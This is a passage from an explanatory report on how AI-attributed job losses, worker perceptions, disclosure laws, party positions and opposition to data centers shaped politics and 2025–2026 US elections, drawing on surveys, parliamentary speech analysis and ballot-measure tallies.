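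The monthly count is also erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The technology can't have improved that much in a month, so the count must depend heavily on when a few large companies announce their plans. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio, where the company is based, led all states that month with 15,790 cuts. Many of those workers may keep their jobs for years, and some may retire before their jobs disappear.

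Companies have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and to hide it. AI sounds better to investors than weak sales as an explanation for layoffs, and some companies may have cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do. The Washington Times (2026) described a survey by the workforce firm Careerminds in which roughly a third of companies that had made AI-focused layoffs had since rehired for 25 to 50 percent of those roles. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that labor data did not support the number of job cuts employers had blamed on AI by then.

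Companies have less to gain from mentioning AI to their own staff. It could anger the remaining workers, who may wonder whether they are next, and "restructuring" is a safer word. Because layoffs rarely have a single cause, an employer can leave out AI without lying. The Challenger count also doesn't capture hiring freezes, which seem to cause most of the measured harm.

### What workers believe

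Three surveys from 2026 asked people about jobs lost to AI. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned YouGov to question 1,250 American workers, as described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,000 people laid off in the past two years, and CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) published the results. The third, which Axios' *Youth poll* reports, covered 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34. The table sets the answers beside the employers' own count:

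| Who | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employers (Challenger count) | AI was the reason for an announced cut | 21% of cuts |
| Laid-off workers | Their employer told them that automation had replaced their role | 22% |
| Laid-off workers | AI or automation played a role in their layoff | 53% |
| All workers | They had lost a job to AI since 2023 | About 3% |
| Adults aged 18 to 34 | They or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI | 27% |

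Axios notes that research suggests AI accounts for a smaller share of job losses than young people think. But the 27 percent is less of an exaggeration than it looks, because the question covers everyone a person knows. If 3 percent of workers had lost a job to AI, a group of ten people would have a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of including at least one of them. About a quarter of people who know the work histories of nine friends could therefore truthfully give this answer.

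The 3 percent figure may be too high. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 3 percent would be nearly 5 million people, while employers have attributed only 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023. In a sample of 1,250, 3 percent is fewer than 40 people, so a few careless or mistaken answers make a large difference. If the employers' count were complete, a young person would have to know the work histories of more than 200 people to have a 27 percent chance of knowing someone who had lost a job to AI. The true number is probably between the survey's figure and the employers' count, since employers have reasons not to cite AI when they cut jobs.

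Laid-off workers often have to guess whether AI played a part. In the Resume Genius survey, 31 percent suspected that it had, although nobody had told them so, and 22 percent said its role had been confirmed. In answer to a separate question about the reasons employers had given, only 15 percent named AI. The most common reasons were cost cutting, at 37 percent, and restructuring, at 31 percent.

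The people who might have had the most reason to blame AI for their layoffs were the most likely to do so. Among respondents, 66 percent of Gen Z believed that AI had contributed to their layoff, compared with 46 percent of Gen X. The share was 75 percent in technology and 42 percent in retail and hospitality. This roughly matches where payroll data show fewer jobs for young people, but those data suggest that companies hired less, not that they laid off more people. A young programmer who loses his job to budget cuts, and then finds nobody hiring beginners, could easily conclude that AI took his job. He would be wrong about that, though AI may have made it harder for him to find another.

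Workers who lost out to robots often blamed imports or immigrants. People may now be making the opposite mistake, blaming AI for job losses caused by high interest rates or overhiring in 2021. Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm ran the youth poll, told Axios that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

### Whom people hold responsible

People who blame AI still have to decide who should answer for it. A March 2026 Blue Rose Research poll of 6,594 people found that 79 percent of Americans worry that the government has no plan for AI job losses. In the same poll, 55 percent said that technology companies should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, while 24 percent said they should profit as much as the market allows. Among Trump voters the split was 46 to 30.

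The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors new technology, attacked the research in *Polling as Propaganda*. ITIF calls the slides "a Democratic Party messaging document" because the last part tests which videos about AI most increase support for Democrats. It says there is no credible evidence for one ad script's claim that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. It also objects that the questions force people to choose between helping workers and enriching companies.

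The criticism of the wording is fair, since the question about financial responsibility mentions unlimited profits, which few people like. Blue Rose also found that 52 percent were concerned about someone in the family losing a job in the next year, while 56 percent were concerned when it asked about losing a job in the next year because of AI. Every job lost to AI is a lost job, so the second number should not be higher. Mentioning AI seems to make people more worried, which probably raised the 79 percent figure somewhat.

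ITIF's claim that Blue Rose primed people with talk of a "rigged" economy is less convincing. According to the slides, Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in December 2025 and about jobs in March 2026, so the first question can't have influenced the later answers unless Blue Rose repeated it. ITIF itself says that governments do a poor job of helping people who lose work to technology or trade.

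Blue Rose also found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue in the past year. Blue Rose was looking for a Democratic message and had no reason to make AI seem unimportant, so this result is easier to trust than the others. How much AI mattered by November has to be judged from the elections themselves.

Voters who wanted to punish somebody over AI had no obvious party to turn to. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026, 20 percent thought Republicans were better on AI and 19 percent preferred Democrats, according to The Washington Times. Thirty-three percent said neither party was good enough, and 24 percent saw little difference between them.

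These polls measure worry, trust and support for making companies pay, but not how people divide the blame for a particular layoff among the employer who made it, the company that sold the software and the government that allowed it. Someone can worry that Washington has no plan and still think the layoff was entirely the employer's fault. The General Motors experiment suggests that such a person would blame the government more if a news story named a specific policy rather than a general lack of a plan.

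When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54 percent chose creating good jobs and 17 percent chose giving people money. This preference raises the question of what people would lose besides pay.

### Work, the threat of AI and political attitudes

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) tested whether people who value their jobs for more than the pay react more strongly to AI. The polling organization More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults for the study in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

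He sorted 6,224 of the respondents by what they valued most about work. For 33 percent it was purpose, learning or contributing to society, for 26 percent pay and benefits, for 23 percent the company of other people, and for 17 percent status. He then tested whether people who thought AI was more likely to replace their own job within ten years held different political views, controlling for income, education, age, country and other characteristics.

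Fear of replacement did not predict support for right-wing or populist parties in any of the four groups. The largest estimate, for people motivated by status, was 0.10 on a log-odds scale for each standard deviation of perceived threat. If 20 percent of such workers would otherwise vote for one of these parties, a one-standard-deviation increase would raise that share to just under 22 percent, and the estimate could easily be due to chance. In Western Europe, workers more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. But that research used data on robots already in use, whereas Jacobs asked people to predict the next ten years. Workers may change their votes only after the losses occur.

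Surprisingly, people who expected AI to replace them took a less negative view of its effect on their country's politics. The link ranged from 0.08 standard deviations among people motivated by pay to 0.30 among those motivated by status. Many of these people seem to like AI. Among workers who expected to be replaced, 54 percent of those motivated by status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those motivated by pay.

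The link reversed among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. Those who expected severe harm were much more pessimistic than average about AI's political effects, by 0.98 standard deviations if they valued work for its purpose and 0.84 if they valued it for pay. In Britain, where Jacobs asked extra questions, they were also more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged. This evidence is weaker because someone who dislikes AI tends to give gloomy answers to every question about it, and Jacobs accepts that this explains some of the link. He also stresses that the survey can't show whether fear of AI makes people politically alienated or alienated people are more inclined to fear AI.

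The survey's results on compensation are clearer. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but 20 percent said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. That share was 23 percent among those who valued work for its purpose and 14 percent among those who valued it for pay. The offers were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that even a generous payment would not fully compensate a minority of workers, and that a government that sent one might get less gratitude than it expected.

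Danish workers, who have generous benefits and retraining, were the least afraid that AI would take their own jobs. Only 14 percent of Britons expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. Denmark differs from Britain in many other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison that Denmark's safety net made people calmer. The Indian respondents were disproportionately educated and urban, so we can learn little about India as a whole from their answers.

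### Laws to make AI layoffs traceable

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Several legislators want employers to state in these notices, or in a separate report, whether AI was a reason for the layoffs. This would give voters some evidence of which layoffs involved AI.

In 2025 New York's labor department became the first to require employers to disclose in their layoff notices whether the cuts were related to AI. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. New York employers announced 5,334 cuts in November 2026 alone, and employers nationally blamed AI for a fifth of their cuts, so it is hard to believe that none of New York's layoffs were related to AI.

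One likely reason is that a company gains nothing by telling a state agency that AI caused its layoffs, though it might willingly tell investors. Another is that the state never made clear what counts as an AI layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

Connecticut and California have gone further, but neither has results yet:

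| Measure | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York labor department rule | Employers disclose in layoff notices whether AI is involved | In force since 2025; no notice has cited AI |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices address whether cuts are connected to AI or other technology | Signed in June, in force since October |
| California SB 951 | Employers notify workers when AI is responsible for mass layoffs; the state publishes quarterly totals | Signed in September, takes effect in July 2027 |
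| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley and Warner) | Companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which publishes them | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (Banks and Hickenlooper) | Employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff; federal surveys ask about AI at work | Introduced in December 2025; Senate hearing in July 2026 |

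Both federal bills have Republican and Democratic sponsors. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has cited predictions that AI could push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within five years. In October 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.1 percent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

A good public count of AI layoffs would help anyone who wants to campaign on the issue. California's quarterly totals, for example, could give the governor's opponents a new number four times a year. But a bad count could make campaigning harder, because if New York's total went into an official report, the governor there could truthfully say that no employer had reported an AI layoff, and people who suspected otherwise would have nothing to cite.

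Even an honest layoff notice would name only a technology, not a government decision that voters could punish. The disclosure rules and the safety net also both miss people who were never hired, the group for whom the evidence of harm is best. A company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoff to report. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes an October 2026 bill by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, that would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. A slow decline in hiring might never cause such a jump, and people looking for their first job generally don't qualify for unemployment benefits.

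Some experts at the July hearing on the Banks and Hickenlooper bill proposed measures that would cover hiring. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. She also wanted to link surveys of companies' AI use to their actual hiring and pay. The occupation data would show whether beginners were disappearing from an occupation, and the linked surveys would help researchers tell whether the companies that had stopped hiring them were the ones using AI.

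## What parties say about AI and work

Better hiring data could show voters which occupations have closed to beginners, but voters can act on it only by choosing another party. In the NBC News poll of early 2026, a third of American voters said neither party was good enough on AI. Parliamentary speeches help show whether voters elsewhere have more choice, because politicians often take a position in debate before their party has a law or election program on the subject.

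### Sorting 1.5 million speeches

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and most of Western Europe. Where a parliament has two houses, they used debates in the lower one.

They first searched the speeches for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, which produced 19,411 candidates. They kept this search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any the search missed. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the candidates in the original language and picked out 5,317 that connected the technology to work, such as jobs, pay, skills or the monitoring of employees.

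The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and which of four responses the speaker proposed:

- **Investment and adoption:** public money for AI infrastructure, or help for companies and public services that want to use AI.
- **Regulation:** limits on surveillance at work, a say for employees in how their employer uses AI, bans, or taxes on robots.
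- **Training:** new skills for workers, and AI education in schools.
- **Compensation:** unemployment insurance, other income support, shorter working hours or a basic income.

A speech could count toward two responses. Chueri and Törnberg withheld each speaker's party from the model so that the party's reputation would not influence the coding, although politicians often make their party obvious.

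To check the model, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand. The model's labels matched the researcher's on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8 percent of cases. For the proposed responses, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels. A second person then coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent and the score for responses fell to 0.83. The model's labels are accurate enough to trust for large differences between parties, but not for small ones.

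About 0.35 percent of all speeches, or one in 285, discussed AI and work. The share roughly tripled from 0.19 percent in 2023 to 0.57 percent in early 2026, partly because politicians talked about AI more and partly because they connected it to work more often when they did.

### Investment first, compensation last

Investment and adoption made up 55.2 percent of the proposed responses, regulation 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation 2.3 percent. Only about 125 proposals concerned compensation, so a few coding errors could noticeably change its share. But even if the model had missed half of the compensation proposals, their share would still be under 5 percent.

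The share of proposals calling for regulation overstates how much politicians wanted to protect jobs. About 36 percent of these proposals concerned copyright, creative work and the media, while 27 percent, or roughly 6 percent of all proposals, were safeguards against job loss. Yet more than half of what politicians said about AI as a threat concerned lost jobs and income, and they rarely proposed paying people who lost work.

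Voters are less reluctant. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) had people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States read about a company that was automating, then rate eight policies from 1 to 5. Retraining programs scored highest, at 4.0 among people who had read only about the costs of automation. More social spending for laid-off workers came second, at 3.7. A basic income and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines both scored about 3.5. Agreeing with a spending program in a survey is easy, so these ratings don't prove that voters would choose a party because it offered one.

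Parties differed little in how much they talked about AI and work, but a lot in what they said about it:

| Party family | Effect of AI on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 9 of 10 speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment |
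| Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats | Opportunity in 80 to 86 percent, threat in about a third | Investment |
| Radical right | Much the same as conservatives, with slightly more mention of threats | Investment |

Voters who want limits on AI at work have a clear choice only where a radical-left party is strong enough to matter. Elsewhere, the main parties of the left and right both lean toward adoption. Social democrats are divided. Their speeches about AI's threats mostly called for regulation, while those about its opportunities mostly called for investment. Training was about equally popular in every party family, probably because it commits a party to little, since a party can support it either to help companies adopt AI or to help workers avoid the consequences.

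When radical-right parties talk about AI, they mostly talk about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. This is surprising because workers more exposed to robots in Western Europe were more likely to vote for these parties, which gives their politicians a reason to warn about AI. Chueri and Törnberg point out that such parties are more used to talking about national strength than about rules for employers. Their finding also fits Chaudoin and Mangini's argument that economic nationalists don't want to hold back an industry in which their own country leads. That argument works better for the United States than for Europe, where much of the AI that companies use is American and a nationalist could attack it as foreign. For now, people who lose work to AI and vote for the radical right in protest are probably supporting parties that would speed up its adoption.

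Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and propose investment, even after accounting for party family, country and year. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. These differences were smaller than those between party families, and they don't prove that a party changes its position when it wins an election. But governments are held responsible for economic growth and run public services that use AI, which gives them reasons to sound optimistic. People who vote for an opposition party because it criticizes AI may find that it is less critical in office.

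### What politicians gain by raising the subject

Politicians may say little about AI and work because it wins them few supporters. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that party leaders' Facebook posts and recent election programs in the United States, Germany and Italy contained little about AI and automation. They also tested what happens when a politician raises the subject, using the 11,418-person survey that showed how little people in the three countries know about AI.

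Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to keep the country at the cutting edge. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of disappearing occupations, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

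| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but only 2.7 in Germany, where the effect could have been due to chance. None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition. Only 320 people signed one on the website, about one for every 15 who had said they would, and 52 percent of the signers chose the balanced petition. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any effect on their policy preferences.

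Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less likely to act and moves them toward the middle, so parties that thrive on conflict have little reason to campaign on it. But only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. A party that wanted to protect workers would say something closer to the pessimistic statement, which raised support for intervention without this effect. A single text from a politician without a party also can't show how people would respond to a campaign in which rivals argue about AI for months.

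The survey ran from October 10 to November 4, 2024, when few voters had heard an employer blame layoffs on AI. Employers now often do, so pessimistic statements might persuade more people today, or fewer if voters have already made up their minds.

Other evidence also suggests that candidates gain less from promising to protect workers from AI than from promising to protect them from imports. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (2024), Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues showed people in ten countries excerpts from speeches in which candidates promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. Some excerpts added populist rhetoric, and others added both populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric. Support was lower for protecting workers from technology than from the other two threats. However, workers who felt vulnerable to technology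 responded to every version of the message about it, including the one that didn't attack elites or outsiders. A candidate could therefore win votes with this message, but how many would depend on how many people feel at risk.

In the United States, Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko found that putting jobs or the economy first did not necessarily win a candidate support, regardless of how aware voters were that automation threatened their own jobs. The Democrats' reputation for helping workers and the unemployed also won them little support among people more exposed to automation, according to *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, published by Britain's Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). Job losses from automation also seem to provoke less anger at politicians than offshoring does. Leonardo Baccini and others found that Americans are more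 likely to favor authoritarian leaders when companies move jobs overseas than when they automate them, according to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026).

### Why promises of compensation are hard to keep

If few workers have lost jobs to AI so far, parties may put off compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that there may not yet be enough people who have clearly lost out for parties to organize around. But waiting may make compensation harder to deliver, because of what economists call a commitment problem.

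Suppose AI would bring its owners and users gains of 100 and cost some workers 40. If the workers could block it, the winners might offer them 50 to accept it, which would leave both sides better off. But once companies have reorganized around AI, removing it would be expensive for everybody, so the workers can no longer credibly threaten to block it. The winners are then better off keeping the whole 100. Workers who foresee this won't believe the offer and will oppose AI, even though they would have gained from the deal if both sides had kept it.

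Rodrik (2017), a Harvard economist, described the same problem, which he calls time inconsistency, in trade policy. Those who gain from a trade agreement have a reason to promise compensation before it passes but little reason to pay it afterward, partly because the agreement makes them more powerful. In the 1980s, the United States began opening its markets to Mexico, China and other developing countries, and the Reagan administration cut the weekly payments under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Many European countries already had generous benefits for everyone, so workers there did not have to rely on a new promise. Rodrik concluded that by 2017 it was too late to win back the losers from trade with compensation.

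The threat of losing votes can make a government keep its promise only if voters remember the promise, know who broke it and have another party to vote for that would keep it.

*The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, applies Rodrik's argument to AI. Workers are probably in a weaker position with AI than they were with trade. Congress had to vote on NAFTA, which gave opponents a chance to demand something in return, whereas companies can buy AI software without asking anyone. Data centers are an exception because they usually need local approval. The winners are also gaining political power early, since AI companies and investors already spend on election campaigns.

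The essay also warns that governments may choose remedies that don't work. In a November 2023 survey it describes, 6,000 Americans and Canadians read scenarios about job losses from either AI or offshoring and rated possible responses from 1 to 5. Retraining was the most popular overall, at about 4, followed by regulation and social spending. But limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. Among American Republicans, immigration limits scored 4.0, higher than retraining.

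Politicians can act on immigration faster than on the other remedies. Retraining programs need legislation and money and take years to show results, while a government can often deport people under existing law and announce the number within months. Immigration limits and tariffs would not stop companies from adopting AI, and both could speed it up by making workers or materials more expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the likely winners from AI, have published policy memos suggesting shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a modernized tax system, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems. The companies may well be sincere, but the memos do not oblige them to support a particular tax when Congress votes on it. If the commitment problem is as serious as Rodrik believed, workers should care more about what becomes law before the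 losses arrive than about what companies and parties promise.

### Proposals in 2026

Parties have started to offer more than appears in the parliamentary record, which ends in April 2026 and leaves out the US Senate, where several of the new American proposals began.

Britain's Labour government was slow to focus on AI but is now giving it more attention. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) reports that in early December Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "it is unbelievable how the salience of this issue has changed" in his four months in office. Burnham said he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. Liz Kendall, the cabinet minister formerly responsible for AI, wrote that the country was unprepared for its effect on jobs. She pointed to Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment, which assumes there will be plenty of jobs for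 young people and has no plan if there aren't.

Other European proposals mostly concern how employers use AI. In Germany, Green and left-wing members of parliament have asked for rights to information, explanation and human oversight when software makes decisions about workers. These rights would help people who still have a job, but not those who can't get one.

American Democrats have proposed taxing the AI industry and spending the money on workers. Before the midterms, progressive plans included taxes on the energy data centers use and on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced a House bill that would tax tokens and pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov,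 *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Casar's office presents the bill as protection against mass unemployment (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), published by his office, describes a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, with money from the companies that benefit most from AI. The presidents of two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, support the bill. So does Jason Goldman, a former White House official who worked on early internet platforms. He says he "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did" (Kelly's office, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

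Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, supports Ron Wyden's October bill on unemployment benefits, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the longer benefits would start once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, more than twice the October rate. The bill would also set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. Wyden announced it together with a plan to make data centers pay more (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026).

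Each design deals with the commitment problem differently. Kelly's fund would collect money from the winners early, while they still have a reason to show goodwill. Wyden's extra weeks of benefits would begin automatically, so unemployed people would not need a vote in Congress when they had the least power. Casar's jobs would become available only if there were mass unemployment, and somebody would have to decide when that had happened and whether AI had caused it.

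A future Congress would have to vote to repeal any of these laws, whereas Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance expire.

Republicans have offered less in payments. Josh Hawley and Jim Banks have sponsored bills that would make employers report AI layoffs. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June, as President Trump prepared to host the leaders of AI companies, policymakers were also considering government stakes in those companies. Public ownership could ease the commitment problem because the government would already hold part of the gains and would not have to persuade anyone to hand them over. It would also give the government a financial reason to want AI companies to grow, and a later administration could sell the shares or spend the dividends on something else.

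These proposals do not yet give American voters a settled choice. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported that Democrats were still working out a clear position on AI less than six weeks before the midterms. Their bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. The sponsors can reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, but Trump could veto them. A veto would make responsibility clearer than it is now, because voters could trace the lack of help to one person's decision.

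## Data centers and AI in US elections, 2025 and 2026

Few American voters have had a chance to vote on how AI affects jobs, but many have voted on data centers, the warehouses of computer servers where AI runs, and on the officials who set electricity prices. Residents can see data centers being built at the edge of town, and the largest use as much power as a city.

An early test came in Georgia on November 4, 2025. The state's Public Service Commission decides what the utility Georgia Power can charge and which power plants it can build. Georgians elect its five members statewide, and all five were Republicans who had approved or defended a series of rate increases. Two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, defeated two of the incumbents with more than 60 percent of the vote each. No Democrat had won a statewide race for state office in Georgia since 2006.

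Voters could very easily assign responsibility because they saw the bill every month, the commission had approved it, and the commissioners' names were on the ballot. It is less clear how much of the anger was about data centers, because customers were also paying for two nuclear reactors that had gone far over budget. Atlanta's mayoral election on the same day also probably raised Democratic turnout.

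In December 2025, before the winners took office, the commission still approved Georgia Power's plan to add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, mostly for data centers. Both defeated members voted for it, after the election had already decided their seats.

Public opinion turned against data centers within a year. A Heatmap poll found the public evenly split in September 2025, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By August 2026, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers nearby, up 12 points since the spring, according to a University of Pennsylvania poll cited in RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*.

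### The local votes of November 3, 2026

In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures for the year. On November 3, voters in ten states decided more than 40, and the side favoring restrictions on data centers won all but one.

The two main counts differ slightly. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 46 wins out of 47, using a tracker he built for the election. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives Ballotpedia's count of 40 out of 41. Neither explains the gap, but sorting both lists into the same categories shows where it probably lies:

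| Kind of measure | Lundry's tracker | Ballotpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halts (moratoriums), all in Maine | 7 | 3 |
| Full or partial bans | 18 | 17 |
| Advisory votes | 10 | 9 |
| Votes on a particular project or site | 6 | 6 |
| Rules about approval procedures | 5 | 5 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 41 |

Four of the six extra measures are town moratoriums in Maine. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that these are easy to miss because Maine's secretary of state does not report local questions, so the tracker had to get the counts from each town. Both tallies of measures have the same exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, so the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

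In Wilmington, Ohio, voters knew who had rezoned land for a data center and could reverse the decision themselves. The city council approved four rezonings in February, covering about 546 acres. Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but in November about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn all four rezonings.

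A referendum also lets voters oppose data centers without giving up anything else, so the issue does not need to be important to them to affect their vote. Local measures can therefore be decided by landslides even if data centers have little influence on the choice between parties.

Some residents who sought a vote did not get one. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, opponents gathered signatures against an ordinance they considered too weak, and the council repealed it rather than put it on the ballot. The mayor noted that the council could pass it again at its next meeting, while holding a vote would have suspended it for months.

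### How the margin varied with the question

The side in favor of restrictions won about 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Lundry found that its average share depended on what the measure asked:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
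| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about procedure that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required developers who want certain tax breaks to provide a financial guarantee, and it passed with 87 percent.

Harwood's measure, one of the five about procedure, would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. About 75 percent of 430 voters rejected it. In Grove City, Ohio, a rule requiring a public vote on large developments passed with only 55 percent. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could influence plans for a data center on the site of a former power plant only if the township adopted zoning, and 53 percent voted for zoning.

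Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture. That is probably right, but five measures is a small sample, and people may have had other reasons to oppose the measures. For example, someone in a rural township can dislike both data centers and zoning, and a rule covering all large developments could also stop a factory that residents would welcome.

Voters rejected all 13 measures in which a "yes" would have allowed data centers, and approved nearly all the measures in which a "yes" meant restricting them. Voters often reject ballot measures they are unsure about, which could have contributed to the 13 rejections but can't explain the approvals.

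Opposition to data centers was also stronger closer to home in opinion polls. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in their state and 65 percent in their own town. National opinion may therefore have been milder than the local votes suggest. Those votes also took place mostly where somebody had proposed a data center or organized against one, and they drew only a tiny part of the national electorate.

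Opposition to data centers was bipartisan. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that Democratic and Republican areas differed little in their votes on these measures (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In the CBS News exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community.

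### Candidates in Ohio, Texas and Georgia

Data centers can decide a race between parties only if voters see one candidate as more responsible for them, or more willing to stop them, than the other.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had lost his Senate seat in 2024, ran ads calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Brown won by about five points, and the Democrat Amy Acton won the governorship.

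CBS News (2026) found in its exit poll that Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the issue won him votes, because opponents were a large majority of voters everywhere and a winning candidate was likely to carry them. Brown also led among independents and people who rated the economy badly, and he might have won both groups without mentioning data centers.

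In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner since 1986. He credited his pledge to fight data centers, saying that ranchers everywhere feared for their water, according to Associated Press' *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). His explanation is plausible for this office because Texas farmers and ranchers compete directly for water, though candidates often credit their own message.

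The governorships of Georgia, Nevada and Iowa also changed hands, Georgia's a year after its utility commission vote. The Democrats who won all five states had taken hard-line positions on data centers, which they often presented as one cause of high living costs. They also ran in a year when their party won both houses of Congress.

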